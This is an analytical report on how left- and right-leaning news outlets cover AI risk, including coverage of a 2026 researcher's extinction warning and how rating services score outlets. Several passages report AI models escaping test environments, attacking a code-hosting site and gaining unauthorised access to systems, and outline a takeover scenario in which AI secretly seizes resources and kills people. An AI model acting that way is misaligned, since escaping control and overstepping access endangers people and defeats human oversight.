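Right-wing outlets report discrimination more than left-wing ones do, but the two mostly focus on different victims. Right-wing outlets warned that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda". They also said that chatbots favoured left-wing newspapers and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets warned that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media". They also reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on Porcha Woodruff, a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested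 after a facial recognition error.

Both kinds of article count equally towards "discrimination" or "misuse", so the percentages understate how differently the two sides see the danger. However, Allaham and colleagues offer these quotations as examples and did not count how many articles used such language.

### Significance and size

The researchers used chi-square tests, which compare the observed counts with those expected if leaning made no difference. Discrimination appeared in 20.2% of all the American articles, so about 94 of the Right group's roughly 463 articles would be expected to mention it, but about 167 did. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results for all the groups, including the articles that did not mention discrimination. The total was 116.5, which would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if leaning didn't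 matter. The Right group accounts for about 60% of that total, although it published under 6% of the articles.

All seven domains passed this test. But a statistically significant gap is only one that chance alone is unlikely to produce, and in a large enough sample even a trivial gap is significant. If 31% of 100,000 left-wing articles and 30% of 100,000 right-wing articles mentioned a risk, the difference would be highly significant, but no reader would notice it. With only 100 articles on each side, a gap between 40% and 30% would not be significant, though it might matter a lot if it were real.

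Cramér's V removes the influence of sample size. With only two outcomes (an article mentions the risk or it doesn't), it is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of articles:

V = √(116.52 / 7,983) = 0.12

By a common rule of thumb, a V of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. By that standard, political leaning has a small association with coverage of discrimination and misuse, and a very weak one with coverage of the other five domains, where V is below 0.07. The differences between countries are no larger, with V at most 0.07.

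However, V is low partly because the Right group is so small, and a reader choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing site would care about the direct comparison. For discrimination, there is a noticeable gap of 11 percentage points, or about one extra article in every nine, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16 points. For misinformation, the gap is less than one point, and the test was still significant because the middle groups differed from one another.

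Even the confidence interval is too narrow, because it treats every article as independent evidence. Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller published about three quarters of the Right group's articles, and each site's editors have their own preoccupations. NewsBusters is part of the Media Research Center, which campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media. A later NewsBusters article, *MRC Warns Trump Admin*, reported the center's complaint that AI companies sign far more contracts with left-leaning outlets than with right-leaning ones.

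If four in five of the 116 NewsBusters articles in the sample mentioned discrimination, the share in the rest of the Right group would be about 21%, which is lower than on the left. Allaham and colleagues don't give results for each outlet, so we can't tell whether something like this happened.

### Where existential risk falls

The MIT taxonomy has no separate domain for existential risk. The closest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and AI with dangerous capabilities. It also covers unreliable software, opaque decisions and the welfare of AI systems. Other domains cover other routes to catastrophe. An article about terrorists who build a biological weapon with AI belongs under misuse, and one about companies that neglect safety in the race to develop AI belongs under socioeconomic harms.

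About 20% of the American articles mentioned an issue in the AI system safety domain. Whether they did was significantly associated with the outlet's political leaning, but the association was very weak (V = 0.05). Within the domain, Allaham and colleagues noticed that left-wing outlets emphasised weaknesses in products, such as ChatGPT's reliance on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-wing outlets emphasised extinction and a "loss of control over human civilization". The researchers found no politicised language in this coverage, unlike in the outlets' articles on discrimination and misuse.

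This fits the 27-country study, where right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones. But the second result adds little independent support to the first, because the two studies use the same database, months and rating service, and their published instructions to GPT-4o contain the same wrong definition of existential threats. Neither study shows whether the right-wing articles endorsed the warnings or mocked them.

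### If another service had supplied the labels

Many researchers use AllSides, one of several services that rate outlets. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) checked such labels against a million articles from 48 outlets and found that outlets AllSides places on the right tended to use the vocabulary of Republicans in Congress, while outlets it places on the left tended to use the vocabulary of Democrats. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in coverage of 5,656 news events.

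Two sound sets of labels can group outlets differently. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* lists CNN and NPR among AllSides' left-leaning sources. In the six-country study, neither can be in the Left group, because each published more articles than Slate, the group's second-largest outlet. Adding CNN and NPR to that group would enlarge it by about a third.

Merging groups would affect the result more. Researchers who use AllSides often combine "lean left" with "left" and "lean right" with "right". If Allaham and colleagues had done the same with their own labels, socioeconomic and environmental harms would have appeared in about 37% of articles on each side, and an 11-point gap would have disappeared. Two business magazines, *Forbes* and *Fortune*, published about four fifths of the Right-Center articles, and these would outnumber the articles from Hot Air and NewsBusters in a merged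 group. The finding is about outlets at the far end of the scale and shouldn't be extended to conservative media in general.

The gap in mentions of discrimination would probably shrink too. If Right-Center outlets mentioned it as often as the middle groups did on average, the rate would be about 22% for the merged right and about 20% for the merged left.

### What other studies found

An earlier study of 7,840 articles, *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, apparently because they worried more that it would magnify social biases. Coverage also became more negative after George Floyd's death in 2020. The study used AllSides ratings to sort outlets, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do with* (2023). The liberal outlets included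 the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, and the conservative ones included the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post*.

According to PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*, a 2024 study by Chang similarly found that conservative media stressed technological progress, while progressive media stressed fairness and preventing harm. British evidence is mixed. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 report by Brennen, in which right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and national security and left-leaning ones emphasised ethics, and a 2023 study by Roe and Perkins, which found no strong polarisation in headlines about AI.

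These results and the finding that the right now reports discrimination more may both be correct, though they seem to conflict. The 2023 study covers the period up to May 2021, before ChatGPT was released and conservatives accused it of being "woke", and its conservative outlets included the *Wall Street Journal*, which is very different from Hot Air. The measures also differ. Allaham and colleagues looked only at articles that reported a harm, so their shares don't measure which side is more negative about AI overall.

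The largest recent test of tone found that AI coverage became less positive at about the same rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used software to score how positive or negative the wording was in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, grouped by AllSides rating with the "lean" groups merged. Tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation is a measure of how much articles typically vary), or about a fifth of a standard deviation over seven years. The change was small but statistically significant.

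The sides did diverge briefly after ChatGPT's release. Paluch compared the 30 days after the release with the 30 days before and found that the trend in tone had improved in left-leaning and centrist outlets and worsened in right-leaning ones. The right may have been starting to grow more suspicious, but two months of articles from 14 outlets can't establish that. The tone score also measures only positive and negative wording, so it can't distinguish fear of extinction from anger about a biased chatbot.

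*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) helps explain what right-wing suspicion is about by examining how Fox News has discussed AI risk since ChatGPT's release. The network presented the risk mainly as a threat from China, as ideological overreach by the left, and as something individuals must protect themselves against. This agrees with the quotations that Allaham and colleagues collected. Hansen calls the pattern a "red-techno scare" and openly argues for a different way of talking about AI, so other researchers might interpret the same broadcasts differently.

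Coverage also depends on which party is in government. *Media Bias Alert*, by the public policy student Christopher Carroll, compares how CNN and Fox News reported on the AI orders of Presidents Biden and Trump. Carroll concludes that both outlets changed their tone with the party in power, even though the orders had much in common. The study covers only two outlets, but it suggests that a partisan gap from 2022 to 2024, under a Democratic president, may not be permanent.

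CSSLab's *How cable news has diverged from broadcast news* describes an analysis of 13.4 million American television news segments on all subjects. Over a decade, CNN, Fox News and MSNBC grew apart in topics and language, while ABC, CBS and NBC remained largely interchangeable. Partisan differences over AI are therefore more likely to appear on cable than on broadcast television.

Podcasts are harder to compare, and researchers have not always considered party when studying them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include AI safety researchers and technology entrepreneurs, to examine the guests' vocabulary, beliefs about causes and values. Conversations of two or three hours suit this analysis because guests have time to explain why AI would or wouldn't escape human control.

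### Why extinction risk does not follow party lines

Conservative commentators disagree sharply with one another about AI. The fullest record is *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, which the progressive watchdog group Media Matters compiled mostly from broadcasts and podcasts of May and June 2026. The group chose striking statements by well-known people, so its list can't show how common each view is among conservatives. Megyn Kelly said she was "very worried about AI" and complained that people weren't discussing the "existential threat" it could pose to human life. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, joined more than 60 of the president's allies in a letter urging the government to test and approve AI models before release.

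On the other side, Ben Shapiro praised AI for raising productivity, and Greg Gutfeld predicted that it would create as many jobs as it destroyed. Dan Bongino argued that the United States had to build data centers because China would otherwise use AI to attack American banks and water plants. Glenn Beck signed at least one open letter calling for AI to be limited or regulated, but he also said that opponents of data centers risk leaving their grandchildren under "an all-powerful AI that comes from China".

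People can oppose AI without fearing extinction. Matt Walsh, a host at the Daily Wire, where Shapiro also works, asked "what good is it to win the race?" if the result is mass surveillance and unemployment. In September 2026, the Daily Wire also published *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, which attacked the news coverage of an Anthropic employee who quit soon after joining and made dire predictions. A single label for the Daily Wire can't convey all of these positions.

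The left is divided too. Senator Bernie Sanders has taken up the subject of existential risk, which drew criticism in May 2026 on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna that aims to deflate claims about AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) presents the left-wing objection at length, arguing that stories of catastrophe hide the harm the industry already does through surveillance, exploitation of workers and its use of water and energy. It also argues that these stories can help the biggest companies, since costly licensing rules keep out smaller competitors, a point free-market conservatives could also make.

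Party loyalty gives people little guidance on whether a superintelligence would escape human control. People who share a distrust of technology companies can draw opposite conclusions from it. Bannon wants the government to restrain the companies, while some left-wing critics suspect that the warnings about AI are a way of selling it. Similarly, Bongino sees rivalry with China as a reason to build AI faster, but Walsh is not persuaded.

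## How outlets reported the extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within a week the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development, and President Trump had called the fear of extinction a hoax. Left-wing and right-wing outlets reported Coxon's warning similarly. Commentators disagreed more sharply, but not along party lines.

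### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Others in the industry had already issued warnings. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition that month, and that OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, issued a warning the day before Coxon's.

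Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, the main Associated Press (AP) report, that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

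Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men and a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks. Constantin (2026) reported on 10 September, in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, that the Pentagon had rejected the warning.

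Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that the industry should slow down. Trump responded with six posts on 14 September, according to *Truth Social posts* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP on RTL Today.

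### The four functions in the news reports

Entman's four functions of a frame make it easier to compare how outlets presented the warning. National Public Radio (NPR)'s *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026) discussed what Coxon feared and how it might happen. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* focused on Hubinger's reply, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) focused on why the subject had suddenly reached the general public. CBS News' *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says* summarised one of CBS's television reports in a few lines.

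| Report | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP (Huamani) | AI could "elude human control" | Companies put beating rivals ahead of safety | Labs are "gambling with our lives" | Senator Bernie Sanders's planned pause and ban on superintelligence |
| NPR (Pfeiffer and Huo) | AI agents could "wipe out humanity" | AI improves AI "so fast that safety can't keep up" | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Government limits, perhaps an "arms control treaty" |
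| Fox Business | AI could "kill all humans" | Labs are "locked in a race to get there first" | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Possibly a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities" |
| Axios | The "risk of human extinction" | AI improves AI faster than people can contain it | "Almost nobody would tolerate that risk" from a plane | Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence |
| CBS (CBS News, summary) | "AI could kill all humans" | None | None | A "global conversation about risk and safety" |

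Most of the moral judgements are quotations from Coxon, and the reporters seldom made accusations of their own against the companies. Axios is the exception, because it made the comparison with a plane itself.

The reports differ most in the remedy they describe. NPR discussed a treaty between the United States and China and explained that it would be difficult because no company or country wants to slow down unless the others do. The CBS summary includes only a call for a conversation. Forlini (2026), a senior AI reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" Coxon's thread did raise the possibility of a temporary ban, which Fox Business quoted. The suggestion was tentative and lacked details, so Forlini had a point, but readers of *Fortune* and Fox Business would come away with different ideas of what Coxon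 wanted.

Outlets also differed in how prominently they reported Hubinger's 10% estimate. Fox Business and CBS News put it in their headlines, the latter in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. AP and NPR left out both the figure and Hubinger's name, and AP mentioned only that two current employees had agreed with Coxon. There is a case for reporting the figure, because it is remarkable for the head of alignment research at a leading company to give such an estimate in public. There is also a case for omitting it, because no one can calculate it from past cases, and Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

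Of the four full reports, Fox Business's gave the most complete account of what Hubinger wrote. It noted that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and worries instead about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Axios repeated the 10% figure without that caveat, so a reader could easily conclude that today's chatbots have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

NPR explained the danger in the most detail. Huo described how companies might use AI to build better AI until safety research could no longer keep up. People could then lose the ability to make sure the systems shared their goals, and the systems could secretly seize resources and kill humans who were in the way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that once AI controls enough data centers, factories and weapons, nobody could recover from losing control of it. Huo added, "we're not there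 yet". Chuan and colleagues had found that newspaper coverage before 2018 was vague about the danger.

None of the four full reports named anyone who thinks the danger is unfounded. AP mentioned unnamed sceptics who suspect that companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. It then reported Coxon's denial that the warning was a "marketing stunt". NPR told its listeners that it receives financial support from Anthropic, but quoted nobody who disputes any step of the takeover scenario. Nearly everyone the outlets treated as an expert builds AI or used to build it.

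Some outlets took a middle position. Hall's *Scientific American* article, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that security experts think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. PBS News Hour interviewed a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and presented the danger as a "theoretical chain of events".

### One wire story, three headlines

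Many outlets did not write their own report. AP sells its articles to other publishers, who can choose a new headline. On Netscape's news site, AP's report had the headline "Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development". ABC7, a Los Angeles television station owned by ABC, began its headline with *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next day, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon had quit "in alarm".

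The text also changed. ABC7's version, published about 80 minutes before the time on the Netscape copy, doesn't mention Sanders, sceptics or current employees who agree with Coxon. Its readers therefore saw no remedy and no suspicion that the companies might profit from the warning, and they had less reason to think that anyone else at Anthropic shared the fear. A researcher who compared the two versions might attribute the differences to editorial policy when they were mostly due to timing, though the station could also have cut the text itself.

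### Small errors that changed the meaning

*Fortune*'s headline also claimed that Coxon was alarmed by what he saw in three years "at the lab", which implied that he had spent all three at Anthropic. He had split those years between two companies. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* reported that he joined Anthropic only in July 2026, so he had been there for about two months.

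The Washington Times (2026), a conservative newspaper, reported Coxon as saying that "the technology" was gambling with people's lives, when Coxon had accused the companies. This slip leaves out the people responsible, so it also drops the cause and the moral judgement from Coxon's frame.

The British left-wing outlet Novara Media published *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026). Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years at most, while Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which is ten. The headline seems to merge the two. Axios made the opposite mistake when it reported that all three Anthropic researchers had warned of destruction "this decade".

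AP softened Coxon's claim by changing "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development" and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". The first change is arguably an improvement, since one former employee can't speak for everyone who builds AI, but the second hides how extreme the claim was.

Outlets disagreed about when Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply were posted. Fox Business dated the thread to Sunday, while AP dated it to Tuesday. Fox Business dated the reply to Tuesday, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, dated it to the day after Coxon's thread. Time zones may explain the discrepancy over the reply, because Tuesday evening in California is already Wednesday in Europe.

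Both well-known and obscure outlets made these mistakes. Coxon and Hubinger wrote in public, so anyone can easily check an article against the original, though few readers would.

### News in partisan outlets

Novara Media and the conservative Daily Wire both printed the sentence "No other human activity poses this level of danger" beneath their headlines. The only difference is that Harding's Daily Wire article, *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits*, added "he insists", which hints at doubt.

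Other right-leaning outlets took the warning seriously. Megyn Kelly's website called Coxon a whistleblower in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). On Fox News, Coxon told Bret Baier that countries had "no other choice but to cooperate internationally", according to a later Daily Wire piece attacking the coverage. The Daily Wire's news page reported the warning, while its commentary dismissed it. A study that combined the site's news and opinion pieces would miss this difference.

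Axios and Fox Business also chose to frame the story with the word "whistleblower", which usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. Coxon did claim that executives who sound calm in the press "express fear privately", but most of the thread was an argument about the future, and Hubinger's estimate was the kind of opinion AI researchers had been publishing for years.

### How the wires handled Trump's posts

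In posts on 14 September, Trump offered a complete counter-frame. He described the problem as a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He blamed "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The AP report, which ABC News published as *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), set these quotations beside long passages from Amodei and Altman. It also noted that Trump had support from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has described the risks as overblown. Trump phoned Huang during a podcast interview, and the two agreed there was too much alarmism.

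AFP was openly critical, calling the posts a "screed" and adding that Trump had dismissed climate change "in the face of scientific evidence". It also quoted two members of the public, one who wanted to rein AI in and another who thought it could be an "obstacle or blessing". But it quoted no independent researcher on either side, so the dispute looked like a fight between a president and the companies, with the United Nations and China joining in.

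Neither wire service explained what would make the fear a hoax, which is a deliberate deception, not a sincere mistake. AI researchers had been giving substantial estimates of extinction risk in surveys since at least 2023, which suggests that many of them sincerely believe the risk is real, but is not evidence that they are right. Trump's comparison with climate change doesn't settle the matter either, because experts broadly agree that people are warming the planet but disagree widely about whether AI could cause extinction.

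Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant the question as criticism of their business sense, but it is also an argument that they are sincere.

### What partisan monitors saw

In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article for the conservative site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) compared the three main evening newscasts from the day of Trump's posts. Bonilla accused ABC and NBC of "echoing hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" and wrote that the "Elitist Media" appeared to be campaigning for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Bonilla credited CBS with letting viewers decide for themselves.

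Three days later, the Fox News website published a column with a similar complaint. In *BROADCAST BIAS*, Graham (2026) called the AI apocalypse the networks' "latest form of panic" and compared it to their past warnings about global warming. Graham has long worked for the Media Research Center, which runs NewsBusters, so the two complaints are hardly independent.

These are advocates' readings of broadcasts they chose, not of a sample. Bonilla compared one evening's programmes and did not define nuance in a way another viewer could apply. The praise for CBS applies only to that broadcast. CBS News had already published *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* on its website and promoted it with Coxon's remark that AI development doesn't look very different from "Terminator".

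On the left, the commentator Josh Marshall, founder of the liberal site Talking Points Memo, made a comparable complaint. He wrote there in *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* that talk of extinction is a "grandiose distraction" from dangers that fall short of it. But he wants regulation, and he compared the present situation to handing the Manhattan Project to a few private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize for the first bomb and no safety rules. In Entman's terms, Marshall accepts Coxon's account of the cause and much of the remedy but rejects the definition of the problem.

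### Do reporters repeat the industry's claims?

The fiercest criticism of the coverage came from the technology writer Karl Bode, who argued in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that the industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate". He argued that talk of doom benefits companies by exaggerating what their software can do and separating executives from their own bad decisions. Like earlier critics, he also thinks it makes it easier to pass laws that protect big companies from competitors and distracts the public from present harms. He singled out the *New York Times* for presenting Coxon's resignation to its listeners as a "rebellion" that would "change everything".

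The point about protective laws is almost the same as Bonilla's, although Bode loathes the Trump administration and Bonilla writes for a conservative group.

Bode's strongest charge is that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence". They had no direct evidence that AI will kill everyone, and no one could have it in advance, but they did have evidence that companies can lose control of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that models broke out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Bode acknowledges these hacks. The disagreement is over whether they are early signs of something much worse. AP described the hacks but did not explore that question.

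Bode also accuses the press of telling people that software had become sentient. The AP, NPR, Fox Business and Axios reports did not make that claim, and neither did Coxon in the posts they quoted. The takeover scenario described on NPR requires AI to be capable and to pursue the wrong goals, but it does not require AI to be sentient.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the British magazine *Prospect*, Philip Ball finds "little interrogation" of where the claims came from. He argues that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He says companies have for years cultivated the myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and the danger becomes further proof of their brilliance. Ball also quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

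None of the four full reports names anyone who doubts the danger, which supports Ball's point about sourcing. Someone can also be good at building language models and bad at forecasting their effects on civilisation. This is a reason to ask harder questions, but it doesn't show that the answers would be reassuring.

The concern extends beyond people who profit from AI. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as a "communications gaffe" or "fear marketing" before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, but pointed out that leading figures had held the same view for years. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Ball reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", which helps the case of Ball's critics. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, is also worried.

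Some of the other witnesses are less independent than they look. Kokotajlo used to work for OpenAI. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board on the same day he wrote that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless alignment becomes more robust.

Coxon answered the charge of marketing in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. This makes a financial motive less likely in his case. Bode objects that he had already made "a small fortune", which may be true of his time at OpenAI. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, and the company could benefit from a warning even if the person who gave it was sincere. It could also suffer, since stocks fell on 14 September at the prospect of slower data center construction.

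The complaint about present harms is harder to judge from a few articles. Axios and AFP both mentioned public anger about data centers in their reports on the extinction warnings, so one article can cover both subjects. Experiments would be needed to test whether stories about extinction make readers care less about present harms.

### Should reporters name the movements behind the warnings?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, raised a different objection in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published before Coxon's resignation. Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters quote warnings of doom without mentioning the two overlapping movements that promoted them. The rationality movement grew up around the online forum LessWrong and aims to improve how people reason. Effective altruism urges people to direct their money and careers where they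 do the most good, and some of its members prioritize preventing human extinction.

Weiss-Blatt names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as these movements' biggest funders, and notes that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. The movements also have influence inside AI companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has boasted that ideas from the forum clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that many of Anthropic's leaders read it or write for it.

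Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. None of the four full reports on Coxon mentions either movement. NPR came closest when it described Kokotajlo as influential in "the AI safety community", but most listeners would learn very little from that phrase.

Ball thinks the industry imposed the story on the public, while Weiss-Blatt thinks activists who want to stop the industry's work did. They can't both be entirely right. Habryka's boast suggests a compromise in which the ideas started in the movements and then spread to the people who founded and run the companies, which would explain why someone can fear superintelligence and still build it.

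Defenders of the warnings can reply that an argument doesn't become wrong because of who makes it. If Hubinger had first read about superintelligence on LessWrong, the reasoning would be no better or worse than if he had worked it out alone. In the essay, Weiss-Blatt calls the movements' scenarios "riddled with holes" but doesn't identify the holes, and then says the validity of the claims "hardly matters", though it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to worry.

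Affiliation is still useful to know because readers can't check a figure like 10% and have to decide how far to trust the person who gave it. It also helps to know whether several experts reached their views separately or belong to the same small community. The same questions apply to people who dismiss the danger. Huang's company, for example, sells chips and would lose sales in an AI slowdown. Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to put warnings in context and not to denounce them all, which most defenders could accept.

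### The case against dismissal

Stanciuc argued that reporters can mislead people by making a serious warning sound silly. Hubinger's statement, Stanciuc wrote, came from the person in charge of the work and described how the work stood. It was "not a leak, a disgruntled exit, or an out-of-context clip". Stanciuc also explained that Coxon had called the companies' safety research inadequate to the pressure of competition, not fake.

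Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company didn't know how to make it safe. The analogy is imperfect because engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of flights, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. But passengers wouldn't board the plane just because the head of safety was guessing. They would want to know the reasons for the guess, and a reporter who called it a publicity stunt wouldn't have helped them.

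Coxon's claim about executives' private fears adds to this case. If executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", journalists who rely on official statements will make the industry look calmer than it is. But outsiders can't verify private conversations, and Coxon didn't name the executives.

Dismissing the warnings is especially misleading when it treats different claims as one. A person may reasonably think that extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, that the chance over a longer period is uncertain, and that the escapes of July already justify stricter rules. Marshall comes close to this when he writes that whether the extinction scenarios are "possible or true or silly is almost beside the point". That works as a reason to regulate now, but a real chance of everyone dying would affect how strict the rules should be and how long companies should wait before building superintelligence.

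### One story among hundreds

The news aggregator Ground News counted 819 articles about Coxon's resignation on its page *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'*. A handful of these articles is enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as that conservative outlets never take extinction seriously or that reporters never explain how it might happen, but not to show how often they do.

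The story was also far from typical, since people had resigned from AI companies over safety before without attracting as much attention. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked what was different this time. Ball suspects that it was the last straw after long-growing unease, and Huo pointed to the escaped agents. A single case cannot show how much either factor mattered compared with Hubinger's reply, the approaching midterm elections or luck.

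A single story also isn't enough to show an outlet's habits. Fox Business quoted Hubinger more fully than NPR did, but NPR had a few minutes of airtime and chose to use them on how a takeover might happen. A researcher would need many randomly selected stories from both outlets, coded by people who didn't know the source, to find out whether either choice was typical. Wire copy would need separate treatment, because changes AP made during 80 minutes of editing could be mistaken for differences between newsrooms.

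## How the main services rate outlets

Rating services try to describe a news outlet as a whole. NewsGuard judges whether an outlet follows nine journalistic practices. AllSides places outlets on a political scale but does not rate their accuracy. Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media rate both credibility and bias. Ground News, a news aggregator, combines other services' ratings instead of producing its own.

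### NewsGuard

NewsGuard scores outlets from 0 to 100. An analyst decides whether an outlet passes each of nine criteria, and the outlet gets either all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated on 14 April 2026, gives these weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
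| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

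An outlet fails NewsGuard's criterion on false content only if NewsGuard thinks a visitor risks being significantly misled on important topics, so a few minor errors don't make it fail. Analysts also check factual claims in opinion articles, but they do not mark an outlet down for its opinions. To pass the criterion on corrections, an outlet normally has to publish at least one correction a year.

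NewsGuard labels an outlet "High Credibility" if it scores 100, "Generally Credible" from 75 up to 99, and "Credible with Exceptions" from 60 to 74. Below 60, it calls a site unreliable and advises caution. Sixty was also the cut-off for the green label that NewsGuard used to put beside links, according to its *Note to Users*. An outlet that fails only on headlines (10 points) and on separating news from opinion (12.5 points) scores 77.5, so it is still "Generally Credible".

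A very different outlet, one that never corrects its errors and names neither its editor nor its writers, can also score 77.5 because it loses the same 22.5 points. To find out what is wrong with an outlet, readers have to consult NewsGuard's written report on it, which the company calls a Nutrition Label.

An outlet that failed only on false content would score 78, slightly more than one that failed only on headlines and its handling of opinion. But an outlet that fails on false content would probably fail on responsible presentation too, because NewsGuard lists the first failure as a reason for the second. Its score would then be 60, or 47.5 if it also left the false claims uncorrected. An outlet could therefore show what NewsGuard considers a clear disregard for accuracy and still be rated "Credible with Exceptions", at exactly 60, if it passed everything else.

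The four disclosure criteria (ownership, advertising, who is in charge and writers' names) are together worth 25 points. An outlet could pass most of them within days by adding names and an ownership statement to its website. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their credibility or transparency practices after dealing with its analysts. Readers benefit from knowing who owns a site, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its articles have become more accurate. NewsGuard concedes that professional outlets in dangerous places may lose five points for protecting their reporters' identities.

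NewsGuard gives outlets a fuller right of reply than the other services do. If an analyst thinks a site may fail any criterion, NewsGuard contacts the owner before publishing the rating and includes any reply in the Nutrition Label. At least one senior editor and the co-chief executives review each label. An outlet that still disagrees can submit a complaint, which NewsGuard publishes.

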